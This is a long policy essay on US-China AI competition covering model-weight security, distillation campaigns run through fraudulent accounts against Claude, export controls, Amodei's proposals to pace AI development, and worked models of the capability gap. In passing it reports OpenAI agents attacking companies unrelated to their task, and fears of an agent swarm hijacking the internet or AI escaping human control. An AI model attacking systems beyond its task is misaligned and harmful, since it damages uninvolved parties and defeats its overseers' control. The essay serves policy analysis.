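Nevo and colleagues assumed that a level 3 attack would involve about ten experts with up to a million dollars, and a level 5 attack about a thousand experts with up to a billion dollars and years of earlier preparation. They advised laboratories to keep weights on a few well-guarded systems, give fewer people access to them, and watch for insider threats. They thought that defending against level 5 attacks would take years of work and help from governments, since no company has much experience of defeating a major intelligence service that has made it a priority target.

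Laboratories have since adopted parts of this. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for its strongest model. It required two people to approve sensitive access and limited how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are such a large file, the speed limit gives staff time to notice a theft. Anthropic said these measures were not designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Google DeepMind has tied the protections in its safety framework to RAND's levels.

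Governments have done less. California now requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and the EU's code of practice for AI companies asks signatories to protect weights against outsiders and insiders. The Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for closed weights never took effect, and the November 2026 rule removed it. The requirement would have governed deliberate transfers, such as an American company copying its model to a data centre in Dubai, but would have done little against theft. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Google's threat researchers warned in September 2026 that model weights are now high-value targets for espionage and extortion.

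### The distillation campaigns

Laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The American complaint is about companies that distil somebody else's model without permission, using accounts obtained under false pretences. Anthropic doesn't sell its Claude models in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese laboratory can usually reach them only through resellers or by hiding who it is.

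In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release. The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

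eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that Anthropic told two senators in June that accounts linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories by September, when it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table uses counts from a report by the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

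| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June to July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | March to April |
| SenseTime | No count; accused of buying Claude transcripts from data vendors | |
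| MiniMax | No count; accused of running a proxy service through a shell company | |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The totals are also a poor measure of how much each laboratory learned, since some of the traffic was ordinary customers' questions. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from users of its own chatbot to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the operators in Alibaba's case collected Claude's written-out reasoning to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model and used Claude to help build training infrastructure.

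Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. But two days before its September report, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it had made development much faster.

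At least one part of the advisory has inconsistent dates. It includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, and the mistake doesn't disprove the wider accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

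China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also called distillation a neutral technique that companies use everywhere, said that American developers had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to reporters, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The charge of double standards is fair about the technique itself, which the agencies also call legitimate and useful. But learning from a model with published weights is different from using thousands of fake accounts to reach one whose developer has refused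 to sell to you.

Companies can defend against distillation by checking who their customers are, looking for unusual patterns of use and sharing warnings with one another. Distillers respond by spreading their requests over many accounts and intermediaries. The agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers or a weaker model, without telling them. The results so far look uneven. Infobae reports that Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, because its defences were too good, but the agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

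The effort is again meant both to keep a lead and to improve safety. Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, warned in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) that the campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies". Anthropic also argues for keeping the lead, and adds that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. This seems plausible, since whoever trains the copy decides which behaviour to keep, but developers who build models without distillation can leave out safeguards just as easily.

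### What each measure withholds, and what it costs the leader

Chip controls withhold an ordinary commercial good. The buyer would have paid the market price, as companies in most other countries still can. The leader gives up large sales. In May 2025 Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 chips and related orders after the licence requirement came in, and expected to lose about $8 billion in revenue the following quarter. The controls also require American suppliers to keep records on their customers' customers, and may lead partner states to look for chips that Washington can't withhold.

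Securing model weights denies outsiders only what they would have had to steal. It is the least contentious of the three measures, because no state can easily claim a right to another country's trade secrets. The leader has to spend money on equipment and staff, and its research slows because engineers need a colleague's approval to access the weights.

Limits on distillation restrict what customers may do with a service that is on sale. The big American laboratories' terms generally forbid any customer, American or Chinese, to use the outputs to build a competing model. Anthropic also refuses to serve Chinese companies at all, which is closer to a chip control, except that the company rather than a government imposes it and gives up the Chinese market by doing so. Tighter checks also make a laboratory's product less convenient for honest customers, and if the laboratory secretly worsens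 its answers to suspected distillers, some honest customers will get bad answers by mistake.

The United States can reverse a chip control by granting licences, as it began to do for the H200. A laboratory can't undo the copying of its weights or outputs, so it has to prevent it.

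## Why are calls to slow AI often paired with export controls?

Many people who want to slow American AI also want to keep American chips and models away from China. The most prominent is Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and asked Washington for most of the controls on AI's spread that it had imposed or was considering.

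### Amodei's two essays

Two recent developments had persuaded Amodei that AI was moving too fast. AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and he thought this had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. In their July break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked companies unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

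His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, democratic coordination and global coordination. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who get permanent, employee-like access to an AI company and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and The Indian Express reports that the evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops. Under democratic coordination, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back may break competition law, so they would need their governments' help. Under global coordination, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

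Amodei imagines four levels of agreement with China, each harder to reach than the last:

1. a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons
2. tests of powerful models before release, for cybersecurity, biological and alignment risks
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
4. a full pause

Only the speed limit and the pause are frontier caps. Amodei considers a full pause unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to check. He models the speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. Aditya Sinha, a policy commentator writing in The New Indian Express, objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions.

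In the same essay, Amodei asked the American government to hold China back. He wanted it to "not sell powerful AI chips" to China, or the machines for making them, and to act against chip smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres (reported in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also asked for better protection against model theft and for steps to prevent "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries" (quoted in NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*).

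News reports differ on how much of this was new. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes the request on chips as one to maintain existing restrictions, while Chen, in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, describes it as one to strengthen them. Read literally, the words Stan quotes are stricter than American policy, since the Trump administration is willing to sell China the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule has since granted at least part of the request on remote access.

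Amodei wants both a slowdown and export controls because he thinks the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and that democracies should keep their own lead "as large as possible". According to The Indian Express, he doesn't think American companies should slow down while Chinese laboratories are free to keep advancing.

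On this view, a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. If American laboratories were nine months ahead and slowed to half the speed of their Chinese rivals, the rivals would catch up in 18 months. With an 18-month lead, the same slowdown could last three years. This assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep their speed when American ones slowed, an assumption ChinaTalk disputes.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The speed limit would be a legal waiting period before a company could use a new model to help build its successor, similar to the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. Anthropic has already adopted a shorter waiting period and delayed a training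 run. A company that waits alone loses ground to competitors that don't, so it isn't surprising that Anthropic would accept a longer wait by law than it has imposed on itself.

The November essay again pairs this cap with controls on AI's spread. Amodei summarises the third step of his plan as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He also backs three bills before Congress (MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security), according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

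Anthropic was asking for export controls well before it asked for this slowdown. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that energy, talent and compute decide who leads, and that China meaningfully lagged only in compute. In a later paper on the state of the competition in 2028, Anthropic called for tighter controls on chips and distillation so that democracies could secure a "commanding lead". Amodei was already giving a safety reason too, arguing in January that restricting chip sales to China would give democracies a "buffer" in which to build AI more carefully, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026).

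### What the controls do for a slowdown

If the United States capped its own laboratories but kept exporting chips, the largest training runs might take place in other countries instead. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a treaty whose members would stop selling chips to states that stay out. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in multiple countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Withholding chips from a country that refuses is a partial substitute for its agreement.

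The two policies also share an origin. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls on AI partly to *compute governance*, the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the chips it runs on. Researchers who want a worldwide cap rely on the same idea. But preventing leaks only justifies controls on countries outside a cap. If China joined one, the fear of breakout would be the only such reason left, and it applies to every member with a large stock of chips. China can't join now because no cap exists.

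Stolen weights would undo a pause even faster than exported chips. If the thief's country accepts no limits, it can continue development from the leader's level while the leader is paused. A slowdown might also make theft more damaging, because a company that tests each model for longer before release must guard a valuable secret for longer.

Unless Anthropic has improved its defences a lot since 2025, a determined intelligence service might be able to steal its model weights at the start of an American pause. Distillation also gives a rival some of a model's capabilities, though fewer than theft would, and only if the rival can get the model's outputs. Weight security is probably the easiest part of Amodei's package to justify, since it would be worth having with or without a slowdown.

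Amodei wants to lengthen the lead and use some of it as a "buffer", time that American laboratories can spend on safety. A company that expects a rival to match it next month will be reluctant to delay a model for more testing, but a company with a two-year lead has time for it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, agrees that the lead is short but wants to keep all of it. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that, with a lead so short, "every month counts".

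This argument for controls depends on how the leading country uses the time it gains. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that export controls have slowed China's progress towards the frontier but only postpone a world in which China has very powerful AI. If so, a wider lead helps safety only if American laboratories use the time to make AI safer before the lead runs out, and export controls don't require them to. A president could widen the lead without improving safety by tightening the controls and refusing any limit on American companies.

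Pairing the two policies also helps with American politics. Four days before the September essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Chen reports that Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown the day after the essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The following day, Trump called them part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. Leavy took the president's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

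Export controls give people who want to slow AI an answer to the worry that China would catch up. Without them, an advocate of a slowdown has to argue that China would slow down too, or that it wouldn't matter if China caught up. In November Amodei argued, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei nevertheless told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down.

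Pairing the two has not yet persuaded the White House to slow AI development. NDTV notes that Trump and Amodei agree on stopping China from catching up, but Trump has been less strict about chips and smuggling than Amodei would like. One reason is that China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, minerals needed for high-tech weapons and other products. The administration has taken up some milder ideas that do not limit the pace of development. Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in late September, calls for steps similar to embedded evaluators, and he welcomes a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

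Export controls also don't address the concerns of critics who worry about Anthropic more than China. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company endorsed the September essay within two days, which did not reassure critics who suspected the big laboratories of protecting themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies couldn't afford to comply with the regulation Amodei wants. It also questions how independent an evaluator can be when Anthropic pays it, as in the company's five-year, billion-dollar contract with the consulting firm Accenture. Sinha shares some of these doubts, but points out that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March and that companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them.

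### Deterrence instead of agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also combines restraint with controls on AI's spread. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which prepares training data. They expect threats to produce the restraint, so their plan doesn't require an agreement between the United States and China.

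Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build AI that could dominate it. It might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then turn to open cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb data centres. Because each side can expect this, neither has much to gain from racing for dominance. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat restrains the United States as well as China, and they warn that an American crash programme to build superintelligence first would invite sabotage.

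The strategy's nonproliferation controls are aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track the materials for nuclear weapons, and help laboratories protect their model weights. A third part of the strategy concerns American competitiveness, and includes making more chips in the United States in case a war cuts off the supply from Taiwan.

China might find this less objectionable than Amodei's package, because China's own ability to sabotage American projects would restrain the United States, and both powers have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. The difference may be smaller in practice, since a system that tracks every chip to keep it from terrorists also makes it easier to enforce a ban on sales to China. Deterrence is also dangerous, because each side would have to notice a rival's project in time and judge correctly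 whether it was a bid for dominance. A wrong guess could lead to an attack on a data centre that was doing nothing unusual.

### Asking for restraint and a wider lead at once

The main objection to Amodei's package is that it asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. Arithmetically, both are possible. If two countries are advancing at the same speed, and pacing then slows the leader by a third while chip controls slow the follower by half, the gap between them will grow.

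It is harder to see how the combination would win China's consent, which global coordination needs. Sinha makes this objection in his article, drawing on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In the outcome called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. As Sinha reads the model, the way to avoid this is for the laggard to become more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't help. He complains that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data with Beijing about AI incidents. The model gives a reason to think that evidence of danger would do more than a shortage of chips to bring China to an agreement. It doesn't prove that chip controls are useless, because it is simple and one of its four parameters is the gap in capability, which the controls presumably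 affect.

Other critics object to how the package treats China, with which its supporters hope to negotiate. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, accepts that the arguments for export controls may be sound, but thinks that putting them first leaves less political room for manoeuvre. He would rather begin with what both sides stand to lose. China's foreign ministry did respond by complaining of "fearmongering", and state media called the plan containment.

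Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. He also sees a tension between seeking that advantage and Amodei's warning, in the same essay, that AI may escape human control. If the warning is right, nobody should assume that the United States would control the AI that gave it the lead.

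The best reply is that the two requests apply at different stages. Amodei thinks the danger could become serious within a year, and arms-control talks often take longer than that, so the United States would have to start slowing down before it had any agreement with China. It is unlikely to do so if China can use the slowdown to overtake it. Export controls would make it tolerable for the United States to slow down first, with the agreement coming later. According to The Indian Express, Amodei argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits.

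ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would shrink the United States' lead less than most people expect. That supports part of this reply by making pacing look more feasible, but it also weakens the case for new controls. If existing restrictions already leave room for a useful slowdown, the United States may not need a lead "as large as possible" before slowing down.

The reply is better at explaining why Americans might accept the package than why China would. With a wider lead, the United States could concede more but would have less reason to. In Amodei's November summary, the controls stay in place while the United States seeks coordination, so China would be negotiating with no sign that agreeing would get them lifted. China would have a stronger reason to agree if the United States promised to relax specific controls once China accepted and kept to specific limits. The Center for American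 Progress recommends a smaller first step, in which the two governments use their AI dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research. They could begin this before settling who should slow down or by how much.

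## What does each kind of measure do to the gap between leader and follower?

Whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on how far ahead of China it is, how fast each country is advancing, and how much of China's progress comes from learning from American models. Made-up numbers are enough to show how each kind of measure would change the gap between any two countries.

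### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that the leader trains its best models with three times the follower's compute, and that both triple their training compute every year. The follower needs a year to reach the leader's present level, so the lag is 12 months. By then the leader has tripled its compute again and is still three times ahead. After *t* years, the ratio between them is:

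ratio = 3 × (leader's yearly growth ÷ follower's yearly growth)ᵗ

When both grow at the same rate, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the ratio stays at 3. In the table, growth of √3 means compute increases about 1.7-fold a year, so it takes two years to triple instead of one.

| Measure | Leader's yearly growth | Follower's yearly growth | Ratio after one year | Ratio after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
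| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Level cap at the leader's present level | None | 3, until it reaches the cap | 1 | 1 |
| Freeze in place | None | None | 3 | 3 |
| Speed limit on both | √3 | √3 | 3 | 3 |
| Speed limit on the leader alone | √3 | 3 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Chip control on the follower alone | 3 | √3 | 5.2 | 9 |

The level cap lets the follower catch up in one year, and a speed limit on the leader alone lets it catch up in two. A freeze in place preserves the ratio between leader and follower. The chip control triples that ratio in two years without slowing the leader's development.

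The speed limit on both countries keeps the ratio at 3 but doubles the lag, because the follower now needs 24 months instead of 12 to reach the leader's present level. A follower might therefore see the limit as a loss, even though it applies equally to both countries. A leader might value the longer lag if it wanted more warning before a rival caught up.

Some rules take away a fixed share of the leader's compute without changing its growth rate. If the leader had to give up half, the ratio of its compute to the follower's would fall from 3 to 1.5 and stay there. A rule that slows the leader's growth lowers the ratio every year, so even a mild one can eventually reduce it more than a large one-off cut.

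### What the example leaves out

Chips that a country already owns keep working after a sales ban begins. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, so a ban would slow them gradually. If both countries froze training but kept stockpiling chips, the gap between their models would stay the same, but the gap in what they could train afterwards might change a lot.

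The chips used to train models can also run them. A leader forced to train less can run more copies of its existing models, and may gain economically or militarily even as its lead at the frontier shrinks.

Better algorithms shorten the lag for any given ratio of compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that methods improve threefold a year. If that holds for both countries and the follower's compute also triples each year, the follower's compute and methods together improve ninefold a year, and it makes up a threefold disadvantage in six months instead of 12.

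The formula treats the two growth rates as independent, which is probably its biggest fault. A follower that learns from the leader's models may slow down when the leader does.

### How far behind is China?

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates the gap at around eight months, and 80,000 Hours at six and a half.

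It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models (those with published weights) four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. But its estimate covered models such as GLM-5.2, which came out before the American measures of autumn 2026. By November Ahmed reported an estimate of up to nine months, and an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the best public American model 65 points and the best Chinese one 47. The firm had just changed its tests, which accounts for some of the difference.

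The choice of tests matters for individual models too. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for it, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Yet Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint American and British government assessment had found K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities.

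Epoch AI also puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at four months. Because American companies publish some weights and Chinese companies keep some private, this figure doesn't measure China's lag, though people sometimes quote it that way.

These figures may understate the American lead, which matters to anyone planning a slowdown. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, bringing it to about nine months.

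Researchers also measure the lag backwards, as the time since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. This equals the time China needs to reach today's American level only if both countries keep advancing at the same speed. In the worked example, two years of chip controls leave the follower 24 months behind by the backward measure, but at its reduced speed it would need four years to reach the leader's current level. A seven-month lag is therefore a poor forecast of when China will match today's American models, particularly if its supply of chips is shrinking.

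### Why estimates of the compute gap run from 3.5 to 100

Estimates of the American advantage in compute vary much more than estimates of the lag, mainly because people compare different things. The widest set comes from IFP and from Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought.

| What is being compared | American advantage | Estimate |
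|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips each side produces | 50 to 100 times | IFP |
| Compute available to the top laboratories | About 16 times | IFP, as relayed by ChinaTalk |
| Compute available to each country | 9 to 10 times | Parrack; IFP |
| One leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart | About 3.5 times | Parrack |

The gap in production is much larger than the gap in access because China uses many chips it didn't make. IFP attributes this to approved sales such as the H200, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and rented computing power. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's newest chips in Thailand.

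The 16-fold and 9-fold figures differ because the first compares top laboratories and the second compares whole countries, including chips that recommend videos or serve a cloud company's ordinary customers. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the top laboratories' share of national compute is about 1.8 times as large in the United States as in China. That is plausible, since much of China's stock belongs to internet companies with other uses for it, though some of the difference may come from how the researchers counted. Parrack's figure of 3.5 compares only two companies, so it depends heavily on which two you pick.

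The laboratory ratios are more relevant to the race to build the best model. The national ratio is a better indicator of how much AI each country could use.

IFP looked at how capabilities have historically grown with compute and concluded that the 16-fold advantage should put the United States about 13 months ahead, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings. The actual lead is about half that. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks gives Chinese laboratories back about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving them four times as many chips, which is the same estimate expressed in compute.

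Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The evidence behind these estimates is thin. Part of it comes from DeepSeek's experiments, in which training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Those experiments didn't measure how many months a large laboratory gains by distilling a foreign rival's model through fake accounts.

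### If the leader slows down, does the follower slow down too?

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, argue that people should be asking how large the gap would be during an American slowdown. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. A slowdown would mainly reduce what China can get from the United States.

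ChinaTalk's essay on drafting is the fullest attempt to answer this question. It argues that China would be 13 or 14 months behind, rather than seven, if it couldn't follow closely behind American laboratories, and that the United States could therefore slow down for longer than the seven-month gap suggests.

IFP's figures show roughly how much difference this makes. If American laboratories slowed to half speed and China kept advancing at full speed from 6.5 months behind, it would catch up in 13 months. But if distillation hides half of China's disadvantage in compute, its homegrown progress would start 13 months behind and take 26 months to catch up. Until then, distillation can bring Chinese models close to the American ones but not past them. Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare China to a water-skier, who can move faster than the boat for a while but can't overtake it.

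The comparison with a skier fits some of the ways Chinese laboratories learn. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can skip much of that trial and error by copying the results. A breakthrough also shows others that something is possible. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

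Because of this dependence, ChinaTalk argues that release delays would preserve the American lead. If laboratories had to give up compute instead, it argues that they would lose some but probably not all of their lead, because each step in capability needs several times more compute than the last.

The effect depends on how much compute American laboratories give up. By IFP's conversion, giving up half would cut their lead from compute from 13 months to just under ten. If distillation still gave China 6.5 months, the remaining lead would be a little over three. The AI Futures Project's rule on compute shares is much stricter. In the group's own modelling, it leaves about 10% of compute for making models more capable. IFP says that leading companies now use more than half their compute to develop new models, so falling to 10% would be at least a fivefold cut. That would shorten their lead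 by more than seven months and put China ahead if it could still distil their models. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore seems sound for moderate cuts but doubtful for deep ones, unless the United States also blocks distillation.

Blocking distillation has both benefits and drawbacks for this argument. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says its own testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning in less than 1% of attempts, down from 54%. If the defences hold, the American lead should widen. But China would also lose its reason to slow down when the United States does, since it would no longer be relying on American models to advance. In the half-speed example, China's homegrown progress would still take it past the United States in 26 months, so the United States would have a larger lead until then but no more time to use it.

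The defences may not hold, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Customers who use Claude to write software can't see its reasoning, but they can still see its actions, such as editing files and running tests. A Chinese laboratory can train a model on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. ChinaTalk thinks coding is where China has relied most on copying leading models, and coding ability is also used to automate AI research.

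Another objection is that Chinese laboratories have learned to do more with less compute. Alvin Graylin told DW that American chip curbs had forced them to be "more creative and efficient". ChinaTalk replies that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect laboratories with less to discover better methods faster. Chinese innovations also spread to American companies. This is a good reply to the claim that efficiency will put China in the lead, but a follower doesn't need to be more inventive than the leader if the leader has slowed down.

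Some Chinese executives also see dependence as a weakness. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he told staff that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap, and would make it hard to get ahead. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it learned to originate. Cutting off distillation might push more laboratories towards this view. If they succeeded in making their own advances, China's speed would depend less on America's, and past estimates of how much a follower gains from the leader's work would no longer be much of a guide.

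### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack reaches a conclusion similar to ChinaTalk's with a different argument. He defines pacing as running AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. He argues that the United States can accept this slowdown because its main advantage is in compute, which he thinks matters more than a lead of a few months in research.

In his calculation, the American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. The extra compute lets it run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some research steps have to wait for others, so he estimates that it works only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. It could therefore match its rival's research speed with about 29% of its own compute. With 57%, twice the rival's total, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and could use the rest for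 safety and security.

Parrack also argues that the United States would remain stronger even if the two countries' models were equally good, because it could run about nine times as many copies. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China spends half a unit on research and one American laboratory matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American laboratories each match China's spending, the ratio is 14 to 1.

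He raises three objections to his own case, one of which is that China might pool its compute while American companies stayed separate. Four Chinese laboratories of the size he describes would together have slightly more compute than the one American laboratory, though by his conversion, four times the compute would only double research speed. Somewhat reassuringly, Hindustan Times reports that each of America's tech giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. But those giants also have cloud customers to serve, and a laboratory may not be able to use all the chips its partners own.

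Export controls might also fail. This objection is more serious because the 9-to-1 ratio depends partly on the controls. IFP thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the advantage to well over 100 to 1 and, together with defences against distillation, might extend the lead to more than two years. If the controls failed, the ratio would fall just as American laboratories were holding back. So Parrack's argument for a cap relies on controlling the spread of AI, much as Amodei's does.

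The United States might also lose its lead by accident, because governments would be relying on estimates of the gap. Epoch AI has put the gap at anywhere from four to 14 months since 2023, and these estimates don't include whatever laboratories on either side are keeping secret. If the United States planned to give up six months of its lead, it could lose all of it.

Parrack suggests that pacing might slow progress little or not at all, because rushing causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. These events show that a laboratory that moves fast can suffer setbacks, but it is much less clear that a slower one would have avoided them or finished as soon.

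He is more convincing on security. Guarding model weights against theft would protect the whole lead, so it might be worth giving up a few months of that lead to do it.

When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. If so, the United States may never slow down, even if its lead is large enough to allow it.

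### Have chip controls slowed Chinese developers?

Chip controls have probably slowed China's progress, although it is hard to say by how much. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that they have slowed it substantially, despite late and leaky enforcement. It also explains that Chinese companies have still released impressive models because controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A country that is short of chips can still gather enough for one good model, but it will have fewer for experiments, for rival laboratories and for serving customers.

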